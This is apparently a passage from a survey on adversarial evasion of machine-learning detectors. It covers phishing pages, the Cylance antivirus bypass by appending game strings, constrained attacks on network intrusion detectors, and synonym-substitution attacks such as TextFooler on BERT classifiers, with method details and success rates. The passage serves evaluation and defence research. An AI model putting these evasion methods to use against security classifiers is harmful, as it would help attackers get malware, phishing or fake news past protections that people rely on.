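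A phishing page also has to fool a person. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people screenshots of legitimate pages mixed with phishing pages. Half the people saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw altered ones. Three of the four kinds of laboratory alteration deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing, but people spotted pages with added typing errors more often. They also spotted the real evasive pages, drawn from 28 of the 100, more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Everyone knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual.

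In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. This avoids the problem with the uncertain pages, but it limits the sample to messages that recipients recognized and reported. To analyse them, the researchers had to build a tool that could get past cloaking, which hides a page's real content from automated visitors. A phisher who uses cloaking may not need to fool the classifier, because the classifier never receives the real page.

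### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product based on machine learning. Its researchers had analysed the product and found that it was strongly biased towards a particular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance's programmers had whitelisted some of the game's files, possibly to prevent false alarms. Appending text strings from the game to a malicious file was often enough for the product to classify it as harmless.

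Skylight reported, in an account reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that this worked on the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC, which coordinates responses to software vulnerabilities, cites a reported rate of about 85% and Cylance's own figure of 50%. Cylance disputed Skylight's claim that the bypass was universal. The two companies may have tested different files, but even by the lower figure, one fixed addition worked on half of the files tested.

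*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) objects that researchers staged many of the best-known "real-world" attacks with no malicious purpose, so it is unclear who would use them. Researchers also found Skylight's bypass, after carefully studying the model. But using the bypass took almost no skill, and CERT/CC warned that unsophisticated attackers could apply it to any program without rewriting the malware.

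### Do cheap tricks make laboratory attacks irrelevant?

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks on network intrusion detectors are impractical because real attackers cannot see a deployed model's gradients. It adds that there is no concrete evidence that any intruder has used such attacks, and that most defences take a lot of resources for little benefit. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related argument in an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He said that optimizing an attack took little effort compared with building a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognizable pattern, and bet that Sophos could block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale.

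Berlin's argument is convincing for mass campaigns, which give a defender many samples to learn from, but less so for an attacker who sends one file to one person. The claim about access also fails for Gmail, because the production model's parameters were public until the study led Google to change them.

The phishing pages support changing laboratory tests more than dropping them. Blurring or removing a logo changes far more of an image than the usual limits on pixel changes allow, so a detector could pass a standard image test and still fail on these pages. A laboratory attack could also search over blurs, crops and missing logos, with or without gradients.

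Another reply is that phishers have no reason to use anything more complicated than a blurred logo while that works, so their methods reflect the defences they face now. Once detectors handle blurred logos, the easiest remaining attack may be one that only researchers use today. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that phishers will keep using their July 2022 methods, but it is a prediction that cannot be tested with the phishing logs.

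It is also difficult to say which attack takes the fewest resources. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which four teams got all ten phishing pages past all seven detectors. The winning team of two used 320 queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days. The third-placed entrant, working alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably with much less human effort. In a test that counts only queries, the winners' attack would appear to take the fewest resources of the four.

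Blocking one easy trick may also lead attackers to another. In a 2020 malware contest, the winning defence combined signatures and machine learning with a layer designed to catch attackers who probe the detector with queries. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted. The winning attackers still got all 50 of their samples past every detector, using a simple, well-known way of hiding one program inside another.

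## Network intrusion detectors and the rules that bind traffic features

A network intrusion detector monitors network traffic and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024) describes two traditional designs. One compares traffic with stored signatures of known attacks, and the other models normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Machine learning reduces the need for experts to write detection rules by hand.

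Attacks on network intrusion detectors are harder to check than altered PDFs or apps. Many public datasets contain only numbers computed from traffic, so an evaluator who alters those numbers has nothing to run afterwards. The evaluator can only check whether real traffic could have produced the altered numbers.

### Packets, flows and features

Computers send data in packets. Each packet has a payload, which is the data itself, and a header, which gives the addresses, the port numbers and the protocol. The most common protocols are TCP, which sets up a connection and confirms delivery, and UDP, which does neither. A flow is the series of packets that make up one exchange between two machines. Monitoring software summarizes each flow as a row of features, such as its protocol, service, duration, and the number of packets and bytes sent each way.

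*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2020) notes that most machine-learning detectors ignore the payload, because inspecting it is slow and encryption often hides it. These detectors are best at finding attacks that involve volume or repetition, such as floods, scans and password guessing.

Most of the tests use a few public datasets. NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a collection from 1999, has 41 features per connection. UNSW-NB15 has 48 features and covers nine types of attack that a traffic generator produced. CIC-IDS2017 contains simulated traffic from 25 people using the internet over five weekdays.

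### A record that no traffic could produce

Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, describe a connection that sends 112,404 bytes in 87 packets. If a detector also records the mean packet size, that value has to be

$$m = \frac{B}{n} = \frac{112{,}404}{87} = 1{,}292 \text{ bytes}.$$

Suppose an attack on the feature vector lowers the mean packet size to 600 bytes and changes nothing else. Eighty-seven packets of 600 bytes add up to only 52,200 bytes, which doesn't match the total in the record. A real attacker could lower the mean to about 600 by spreading the same data over 187 packets, but this would change the packet count and probably the duration. Sending only 52,200 bytes would leave out more than half of the data. The detector may react to these side effects, which are missing from the altered record.

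Other rules come from the protocols. A UDP flow has no TCP flags, and a packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, so sending 112,404 bytes takes at least 75 packets. An attacker also has little control over some features, such as how long a reply takes to arrive.

Attacks designed for images easily break such rules. Chernikova and Oprea ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that misleads a neural network, against a detector of malicious web domains. In one record, a single machine had contacted the domain 15 times. The attack raised the total number of connections to 233.56 and the average per machine to 59.94, but the two must be equal when there is only one machine.

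### Tests that left the rules out

In *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022) found that most earlier attacks on intrusion detectors ignored these rules or enforced only simple ones. For example, IDSGAN kept the features of NSL-KDD's attack records that the attack needed and replaced the rest without checking that the new values were consistent.

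*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* measured the effect with seven standard attacks on NSL-KDD. Its highest invalid rate, 80.3%, comes from that dataset alone and may not apply to others. The study also created adversarial records with one neural network, tested them on other detectors, and repeated the comparison after removing the invalid records. The table gives the attacks' success, which the paper calls severity, before and after filtering. JSMA alters the few most influential features, while projected gradient descent (PGD) tends to alter all of them.

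| Detector | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 36.3% → 25.6% | 35.8% → 25.6% | 53.8% → 1.7% |
| Random forest | 41.6% → 4.3% | 39.2% → 31.4% | 48.0% → 4.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.4% → 44.1% | 35.3% → 25.8% | 38.4% → 0.9% |
| Convolutional network | 23.8% → 10.0% | 8.5% → 1.9% | 54.4% → 0.2% |

PGD looks like the most dangerous of the three attacks against every detector in the table before filtering, but it has almost no effect afterwards. Carlini–Wagner still succeeds after filtering on about a quarter to a third of records against three of the four detectors. An evaluator who used only PGD would therefore overestimate the danger without the filter and underestimate it with the filter.

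JSMA's success rate against the nearest-neighbour detector rose after filtering. That could not happen if both figures were shares of all attempted records, because removing records cannot increase the number of successes. The figures after filtering are therefore probably success rates among the valid records only, which differ from valid success rates.

The filter is also lenient. As printed, it checks that the protocol, service and flags are compatible and that yes-or-no features are 0 or 1 after rounding. It does not check whether rates agree with the counts they are calculated from, so a complete list of rules would probably reject more records.

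The study also found that PGD and three other attacks produced no valid records against a convolutional network, which it presents as a sign that complex models are more robust. But the result may only mean that those attacks break the rules more often on such networks. An attack that followed the rules from the start might still have succeeded.

### Learning the rules from records

Writing out every rule by hand is difficult, and experts may miss some. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, learned the rules from data instead. Their method lists every rule that fits a template, then deletes any that a real record breaks.

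Suppose the records give only the protocol and the service. Remote login (SSH) uses TCP, clock setting (NTP) uses UDP, and address lookup (DNS) can use either. Every rule in the template says that the protocol is in one set or the service is in another. Checking the four real combinations leaves a list of rules equivalent to these two:

- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS.

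Together they forbid SSH over UDP and NTP over TCP, without an expert having to specify either.

If the sets in the template can be large, the rules become so specific that they accept only the training records. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore allowed only one value per feature in each rule. This setting rejects the fewest records, and they called it the worst case for the defender. In the example above, it would leave no rules, so SSH over UDP would pass. With more features, it still produced 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD and 1,995 for a dataset of phishing websites.

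The time needed to learn rules grows exponentially with the number of features, so the study reduced NSL-KDD to 11 features and the phishing data to 10. It also required each altered feature to stay within the range seen in the sample's original class. For example, the packet rate of an altered flood had to stay within the range seen in recorded floods.

Up to 82% of the records that PGD produced broke the learned rules. Sheatsley and colleagues then repaired the invalid records with a solver that could change at most a fifth of the features, or two in either dataset. On the phishing data, this restored 34% of the model's accuracy, and they concluded that the rules themselves provide robustness.

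That conclusion is doubtful because the scoring counted any record the solver could not repair as correctly classified. The solver could not repair about 40% of PGD's phishing records, and these failures could account for most or all of the gain. Sheatsley and colleagues also designed an attack that changes one feature at a time, and the solver could repair nearly all of its records. The 82% therefore reflects the choice of PGD more than the difficulty of following the rules.

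The learned rules can also be too strict. The rules that Sheatsley and colleagues learned from the NSL-KDD training data alone rejected 1.7% of the test records, which came from the same recorded traffic. An evaluation that enforces such rules leaves some of the attacker's real options untested.

A year earlier, Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, reached almost the opposite conclusion, that such rules do not appear to make a detector robust. Their attack enforced protocol rules at every step. If it changed a UDP file-transfer service to one that runs over TCP, it also switched the protocol to TCP and zeroed every feature that TCP does not use. It succeeded on more than 95% of the records it attacked from NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, and about half the time even when it could change only five randomly chosen features.

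The two studies used different rules and models, so their figures are not directly comparable. They also enforced the rules at different stages, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The 2021 study's evidence for robustness comes from an attack that ran without the rules, followed by a solver that corrected the results. The 2020 attack stayed within its rules at every step.

But an attack that follows protocol rules may not work. The 2020 attack often changed the service to IRC, a chat protocol, because most IRC records in NSL-KDD are harmless. A record of a password-guessing attack may still follow the protocol rules after that change, but the attack itself would have to work over IRC. Sheatsley and colleagues also kept the features that define an attack fixed and report that evasion was still possible.

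### Changing related features together

*FENCE* maintains the arithmetic relations between features as it searches. At each step, it uses the detector's gradient to find the most influential feature. If that feature is independent of the others, the attack adjusts it directly. If not, the attack adjusts one representative of its group and recalculates the rest. For instance, when the attack raises the total number of connections, it also updates the average and, where necessary, the minimum and maximum. If the new record is too far from the original, the attack halves the step and tries again.

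Chernikova and Oprea compared *FENCE* with repairing records after an attack, using 412 malicious domains that their detector had classified correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attack evaded the detector on 98% of them but produced impossible records. When they recalculated the dependent features at the end, 2 of the 412 records still evaded detection, or about 0.5% (the paper prints 0.005%). *FENCE* succeeded on 98.3% within the same distance limit.

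An evaluator who ran only the repaired attack would have measured 99.5% robust accuracy for a detector that a better attack could almost always evade. Even a version of *FENCE* that chose features at random succeeded on 91.7% of records, so the search mainly had to keep the features consistent as it changed them.

A record can have correct arithmetic and still be invalid. In the paper's corrected version of the impossible record, the total and the average agree, but both are 233.56 connections. If these features are plain counts, the corrected record is still impossible, because counts must be whole numbers. They may instead be averages or rescaled values, since the original data also contain fractional byte totals.

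The second test used recorded botnet traffic, with features that summarize each minute of activity on 17 types of port. The simulated attacker could only add connections, leaving the original malicious traffic unchanged. The attack succeeded on 99% of records at the larger distance limits, using at most 12 new connections each time. In one example, the attacker added 12 connections like the one with 87 packets, all to an outside machine that the attacker controls and that never replies.

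This is much closer to a real attack than an altered average, because the paper specifies the traffic an attacker would have to send. But Chernikova and Oprea calculated the log entries and do not report sending the connections. They also retrained the domain detector on *FENCE*'s consistent records, which cut the attack's success to 16.5%. Other researchers have tried to harden botnet detectors with records that break the rules.

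### When a rule-abiding attack is too weak

The same problem affects any classifier of tabular data, including loan applications, where the instalment can be calculated from the other columns. In phishing data, a web address cannot be shorter than the host name inside it, and in botnet data, a total over several connections cannot be smaller than the largest single value it includes. These rules exclude many of the changes an attacker could otherwise make, and a simple attack may fail only because it cannot find a change that satisfies them.

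*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) addresses this by running three attacks in order of increasing cost. Each one treats the rules as part of what it is trying to optimize. A rule becomes a function $g(x)$ that equals zero only when the record obeys it. For the mean packet size, a suitable function is

$$g(x) = |B - n\,m|,$$

which gives 60,204 for the impossible record with a mean of 600 bytes. The first two attacks follow gradients and add such penalties to their loss. The third is a genetic search like the one that defeated Simonetto and colleagues' botnet detector. A checker then verifies the rules, and a repair step can correct the record. Repair is less likely to undo the attack here, because the search has been aiming for valid records all along.

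The combined attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) includes a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. An attack with a badly chosen step size can fail against a weak model, making the model look robust. The paper reports that this gradient attack produces valid adversarial records more effectively than other gradient attacks. It tests the combined attack on four datasets and five types of neural network, with ordinary and adversarial training.

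*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) used the combined attack to test more than 200 models in five applications across finance, healthcare and security. The benchmark includes seven defences inspired by image research, with and without extra synthetic training data. Testing every model against the same strong attack makes the scores easier to compare, because developers can't make a defence look good by choosing a weak attack.

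Even a strong attack on tabular data cannot show that someone could make the change in practice. Doubling the income on a loan application may break no rule between columns, but the applicant might need forged documents to support it, whereas they could shorten the loan term just by asking.

### Budgets in the attacker's costs

*FENCE* limits the distance between the original record and the altered one, so it treats equal numerical changes as equally difficult. One altered record evaded the domain detector partly by raising the domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If these are days, an attacker who registered the domain would have to wait almost nine more years. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge the cost and suggest holding this feature constant if the cost is prohibitive. The same record also increased the bytes sent and received more than a thousandfold, which would probably be easy.

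Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, treat robustness in terms of what an attack costs and what it is worth to the attacker. If $c_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$, a simple budget of this kind is

$$\sum_i c_i(x_i, x_i') \le C.$$

Suppose, with invented prices, that an old domain costs \$400 and a thousand extra connections cost \$2. A phisher who expects to earn \$300 from a site would not buy the domain but could afford many extra connections. A fraudster who expects to earn \$10,000 could easily afford the domain too.

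The budget therefore depends on which attacker the evaluator has in mind, which makes it more informative than an arbitrary distance. But the effort assigned to each feature change is an estimate. If the evaluator sets these estimates too high, the test leaves out attacks the attacker could carry out, and the detector looks stronger than it is. Adding up separate estimates can also give the wrong total when a single action, such as adding a connection, changes several features.

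### From feature vectors to packets

*NIDSGAN*, by Zolbayar and colleagues, also works on feature vectors, although its full title includes the word "practical". One neural network generates changes to attack records, and a second is trained to distinguish the altered records from real ones. The first network learns to evade the detector with small changes that the second cannot recognize. The method does not change features that define the attack or depend on the protocol, and it keeps the others within the range seen for that type of attack.

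The attack succeeded about 99% of the time on average when the attacker had full access to the detector's training data. Its success fell to 85% without that access and to 70% when the attacker also had very few records to learn from. Enforcing the rules did not prevent evasion, but the attack then needed changes twice as large to reach 80% success on both NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017.

The listed rules do not require a total to equal its count times its mean, so some of the successful records may be impossible. Zolbayar and colleagues suggest existing tools that could replay the altered flows as real traffic, but they leave that to future work and so do not test whether the malicious function survived.

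Han and colleagues alter the traffic itself. Their attacker cannot see the detector's outputs and trains a substitute model instead. The attack first looks for feature values that the substitute is likely to accept as harmless. It then searches for a version of the real traffic $\hat{t}$ whose features come as close as possible to those values. Overall, it tries to solve

$$\min_{\hat{t}} \; C'(E'(\hat{t})) + \lambda\, L(\hat{t}, t) \quad \text{subject to } \hat{t} \in M_s(t),$$

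where $E'$ extracts the features, $C'$ is the substitute's malice score, and $L$ measures how far the new traffic departs from the original $t$. The weight $\lambda$ makes extra traffic and delay count against the attacker. Because the features come from altered packets, totals and averages agree automatically, and so do any relations that nobody thought to list.

In half of the cases tested against Kitsune, a research detector that looks for unusual traffic, more than 97% of the malicious traffic evaded detection. In most cases, the evasion rate fell by more than half when the features that the attack manipulated most were removed.

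The set $M_s(t)$ contains only changes that Han and colleagues define as preserving the malicious function. As with the transplanted Android apps, this guarantee comes from the design, and it holds only if the listed changes are in fact safe. Changing traffic can also weaken an attack while leaving every packet valid. A slow scan can still find open ports, but a flood that arrives slowly enough may no longer overwhelm its target. A convincing test would therefore have to measure the effect on the target as well as the detector's output.

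### Are these attacks impractical?

In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (draft, March 2026), elShehaby and Matrawy argue that research on these attacks is far removed from what intruders can do. They set out the steps an attacker would need to take and ask which are feasible. Attackers rarely know a detector's parameters. Outsiders also cannot see its scores or alarms, which rules out attacks that rely on queries. An attacker who can only send packets cannot change a feature vector directly, and a change to a packet has to survive both feature extraction and any later processing.

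They consider attacks that need no queries the most practical kind. However, random changes give inconsistent results, and the alternative is to train a substitute model and hope that the attack transfers to the real detector.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, also assume that the attacker does not query the target detector, partly because it might block an attacker who did. Their substitute for the target combines several types of model, including decision trees, which many intrusion detectors use. The attack succeeded 70% of the time on average across two datasets, but it assumes that the attacker knows some of the training data and some of the features. It keeps its changes within limits meant to represent real traffic.

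These results weigh against the claim that evasion is impractical in general. Han and colleagues' attack changes packets and needs neither the detector's parameters nor its outputs, so it avoids the main obstacles that elShehaby and Matrawy describe. Its black-box form does not require knowledge of the exact features either. But the evidence comes from research detectors, and success against Kitsune does not show how often the attack would work against a company's detector with other defences around it.

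elShehaby and Matrawy's other argument is that most studies attack a model that never changes. Deployed detectors may retrain regularly as traffic changes, so an attack prepared against last month's model may fail today. In their experiments, periodic retraining on recent data reduced the effect of gradient-based attacks, even though the new data included no adversarial examples.

That is a good reason to include retraining in tests, but the value of retraining depends on whether the attacker can adapt. Reusing old adversarial records against a new model shows how quickly those records go out of date. An evaluator also has to create new attacks, using a substitute model trained on recent data, to find out whether the new model is more robust.

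Zhang and colleagues found that models could reach high accuracy using only features that are easy to manipulate, and they attribute the success of transferred attacks to different models relying on the same features. If they are right, a detector retrained every week on those features may stay partly vulnerable because it keeps learning to rely on them. Removing the features, as Han and colleagues did, may then help more than retraining.

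## Synonym-substitution attacks on text classifiers

An evaluator can use arithmetic to check whether a traffic record is internally consistent, but no formula shows whether a sentence has kept its meaning. Text is easier to attack than traffic in one respect, because a person could send any string of words. But the altered text must still make sense to a reader and keep its original meaning. A scam message that nobody understands earns the scammer nothing, and if the changes to a film review make it condemn the film, a classifier that labels it negative is correct.

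Synonym-substitution attacks try to avoid both problems by replacing words with synonyms until the classifier misclassifies the text. Their raw success rates often exceed 80%. Researchers who had people read the altered texts got very different estimates of how many were valid, largely because they asked different questions.

### How TextFooler chooses its words

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that has access to the classifier's predicted label and confidence. Later studies often use TextFooler as their test case.

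The attack first finds the words that matter most by deleting each one in turn. If $F_Y(X)$ is the classifier's confidence in the correct label $Y$ for the text $X$, the importance of word $i$ is

$$I_i = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus i}),$$

where $X_{\setminus i}$ is the text without that word. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in confidence for the new label. TextFooler sorts the words by this score and skips common function words such as "the" and "when".

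It then takes the words in order and looks for replacements in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that related words lie close together. The attack measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. It takes up to 50 of the nearest words and drops those that are a different part of speech. It then tries each remaining word in the text and compares the result with the earlier text using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a passage into one list of numbers. The attack discards candidates that fall below a similarity threshold.

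TextFooler queries the classifier with the remaining candidates. If any of them change the label, the attack picks the one most similar to the original text and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

Jin and colleagues attacked several classifiers, including BERT, a Google language model they fine-tuned for each task. On short reviews of films, the attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. On average, it replaced 16.7% of the words in a review and queried the model 166 times. When the attack picked words at random instead of ranking them, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

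The fake news result is the closest to a real security problem. The attack cut accuracy from 97.8% to 19.3%, but it made real articles look fake much more easily than it made fake ones look real. Only the latter helps someone spreading fake news. The attack also needed about 4,400 queries per article, which a live service might detect.

### An opposite and a wrong sense in one review

Word embeddings are learned from the contexts in which words appear, so opposites such as "good" and "bad", which both appear before "film", can end up close together. TextFooler therefore uses a "counter-fitted" embedding, adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart, although the adjustment does not always work.

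*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows how TextFooler altered a positive review of the film *Pumpkin*. The critic writes that the film presents an impossible romance and dares viewers to say why it is impossible, which "forces us to confront what's possible". TextFooler changed one "impossible" to "conceivable", which reverses the critic's point. It also changed "forces" to "vigour", a synonym for the noun "force" but not for the verb used here. The part-of-speech filter did not prevent this, probably because it lets nouns and verbs replace each other. BERT classified the original review as positive with 99.5% confidence and the altered one as negative with 54.8% confidence.

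A reader might still guess that the critic liked the film, even though the sentence no longer makes sense. Whether this counts as a valid attack depends on whether the text must keep its label or its meaning.

### Four constraints, and what happened when they were enforced

Morris and colleagues proposed four kinds of constraint. Semantics requires the text to keep its meaning, and grammaticality requires it to stay grammatical. Overlap limits how many characters or words may differ. Non-suspicion requires that the text not seem altered to a reader. In their example, changing "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" in Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning but would make most readers suspicious.

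They tested TextFooler and an older attack, GeneticAttack, which uses a genetic search. For each combination of attack and dataset, they showed 100 successful examples to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Ten workers rated each example from 1 to 5 on whether the changes preserved the meaning, where 4 meant "agree". TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. The workers often disagreed with each other, and on average only about five of the ten chose the most common answer.

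In a separate test on film reviews, workers judged whether each text was original or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They marked 57% of the altered reviews and 18.6% of the originals as altered.

The study's best-known figure, that 38% of the altered texts contained new grammatical errors, came from LanguageTool, a free grammar checker. It found new errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. The rate also depends on text length. TextFooler's rate was 28.3% on short film reviews and 61.2% on longer reviews of businesses, where the attack has to replace more words.

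Morris and colleagues then built a stricter TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 (0.7 according to the original TextFooler paper) to 0.9 and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, measured with a different encoder. They chose both thresholds by asking workers which changes preserved meaning. The new version also rejected any change that made LanguageTool report a new error.

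The table gives raw success rates against BERT. The last three columns show the stricter attack with one of its filters removed. IMDB consists of long film reviews, Yelp of business reviews and MR of short film reviews. In SNLI, the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter version | No word threshold | No sentence threshold | No grammar check |
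|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% | 9.0% |

The attack's success rate fell by between 71 and 88 percentage points across these four datasets and a fifth. The word-similarity threshold caused most of the drop, while the grammar check changed the rate by less than two points. On IMDB, removing the word threshold but keeping the sentence threshold and grammar check made the attack as successful as the original.

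Both versions use the same search, so the search caused none of the fall. A better search could recover some of it, but probably not much. Under the strict rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 12.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's on 10.6%, but GeneticAttack's used more than 160 times as many queries. Under the loose rules, the rates were 95.0% and 91.1%. TextFooler's apparent advantage over GeneticAttack in an earlier comparison came from accepting less similar words.

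Neither set of rates measures robustness to valid substitutions. The loose filters admit many texts whose meaning has changed, so they understate robustness. The strict filters can reject valid substitutions, which pushes the estimate up. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT is Robust!* that people accepted some substitutions that score below both strict thresholds. But workers "agreed" only on average that the stricter attack preserved meaning, so some of its successes are probably still invalid.

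### A threshold that let the text drift

Hauser and colleagues found that much of TextFooler's success depended on its sentence filter comparing each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original. The attack's published pseudocode does the same. Each change can then pass the filter while the text moves steadily further from the original.

They kept the original thresholds but compared every version with the original text. TextFooler's success rate fell from 84.99% to 24.95% on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, and from 90.47% to 49.22% on Yelp. Removing the sentence filter had raised the rate only to 88.79% on AG News and 91.40% on Yelp, so the filter as first written had barely restricted the attack. With the word threshold at 0.8 and the sentence threshold at 0.90, the rate fell to 7.51% on AG News and 11.09% on Yelp.

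The sentence filter matters more in these results than in the tests by Morris and colleagues. The studies used different encoders and texts, so they do not establish which filter matters more in general. They show that a success rate means little unless the reader knows the exact rule for accepting a substitution.

### What the automatic filters miss

Tightening a threshold helps only if valid substitutions score higher than invalid ones. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) tested whether they do and examined where the candidate substitutions come from.

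The comparison covers four sources of substitute words: WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms by sense; the counter-fitted embedding; and two methods that use BERT. In the first BERT method, a word is hidden and BERT predicts what fills the gap. In the second, BERT receives the whole sentence and predicts words for each position.

The PWWS attack takes its synonyms from WordNet, which should be the safest source, but often picks one for the wrong sense of a word because it pools the synonyms for every sense. In "I highly recommend it", PWWS can replace "recommend" with "commend", which fits, or with "urge", which belongs to another sense. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news stories. About 20% of the replacements matched the sense in the sentence, 75% matched a different one, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

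The other sources did worse. This table gives the average make-up of a list of 30 candidates.

| Source | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Opposite | Other form of the word | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embedding | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

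For "Private" in a headline about a private space team, the embedding's suggestions included "Clandestine", "Confidentiality" and "Soldier". With the word hidden, BERT's suggestions included "google" and "ukrainian". Many words can often fit a gap grammatically but change the meaning.

The zero for opposites may be consistent with the *Pumpkin* review, because Chiang and Lee counted only opposites that WordNet lists, for words in news stories, and "conceivable" may not be a listed opposite of "impossible". Their other counts also depend on WordNet. A word outside the synonym list can still be a fair substitute, and a program decided which sense each word had, so some labels are probably wrong. They did not ask people to judge the last column. The figures are good evidence that the candidate lists are poor, but they don't precisely measure the rate of invalid attacks.

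The filters did not make up for the poor candidates. Word similarity separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly but did little to separate right senses from wrong ones. It also tended to score other forms of the same word, such as "vote" and "voted", above true synonyms. The Universal Sentence Encoder rated sentences with antonyms about as highly as those with synonyms. Even after swaps with random common words, sentence similarity mostly stayed above 0.80, not far below the thresholds attacks use. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) attacks the filters directly by searching for antonyms that keep the similarity score as high as possible.

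LanguageTool also missed many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 sentences in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs in each into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported an average of only 0.97 errors per sentence. Ungrammatical substitutions could therefore pass the stricter TextFooler's filters, since the high similarity requirement favours other forms of the same word and the grammar checker often accepts them. One of its successful attacks changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". Morris and colleagues report that the stricter attack introduced no grammatical errors, but they counted errors with LanguageTool, the same tool the attack had to satisfy.

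### What people made of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues had tested TextFooler's output with human judges and got much better results. Two native speakers judged 100 altered film reviews. Their labels for the altered and original reviews agreed 92% of the time, and the average similarity score was 0.91, where 1 means "similar" and 0.5 means "ambiguous".

The wording of the question probably explains part of the gap. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to call two passages "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. They instead highlighted the changes and asked whether these preserved the meaning.

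Hauser and colleagues evaluated individual word substitutions. They took 100 from each of four attacks, showed each one with a few words of context to five workers, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it preserved the meaning. TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its substitutions scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). The figures were 13% for PWWS, and 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE, which both take their candidate words from BERT.

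Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every swap in a text would be valid. If a share $v$ of swaps is valid and $p(i)$ is the chance that an attack changes $i$ words, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, v^i.$$

With $v = 0.24$, an attack that changes two words is valid 5.8% of the time, and one that changes five words is almost never valid. Overall, about 4% of TextFooler attacks and 1% of BAE attacks were estimated to be valid, which is the source of the claim that 96% to 99% of these attacks do not preserve meaning.

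The formula assumes that swaps succeed or fail independently. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimates too high, because several doubtful changes in one text are harder to accept than one. But the assumption could also make them too low. If half of the texts had good substitutes for 48% of their words and the other half had none, the average would still be 24%, but two-word attacks would be valid 11.5% of the time, about twice what the formula gives.

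*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger study, with 378 adults, nine attacks and more than 3,000 texts from three sets of reviews. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time. They labelled each one positive or negative, judged its grammar and clarity, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. If they suspected a computer, they marked the words they thought it had changed. Later they saw other altered reviews, first alone and then beside the originals, and rated how well the changes had preserved the meaning.

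| Attack | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original reviews) | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
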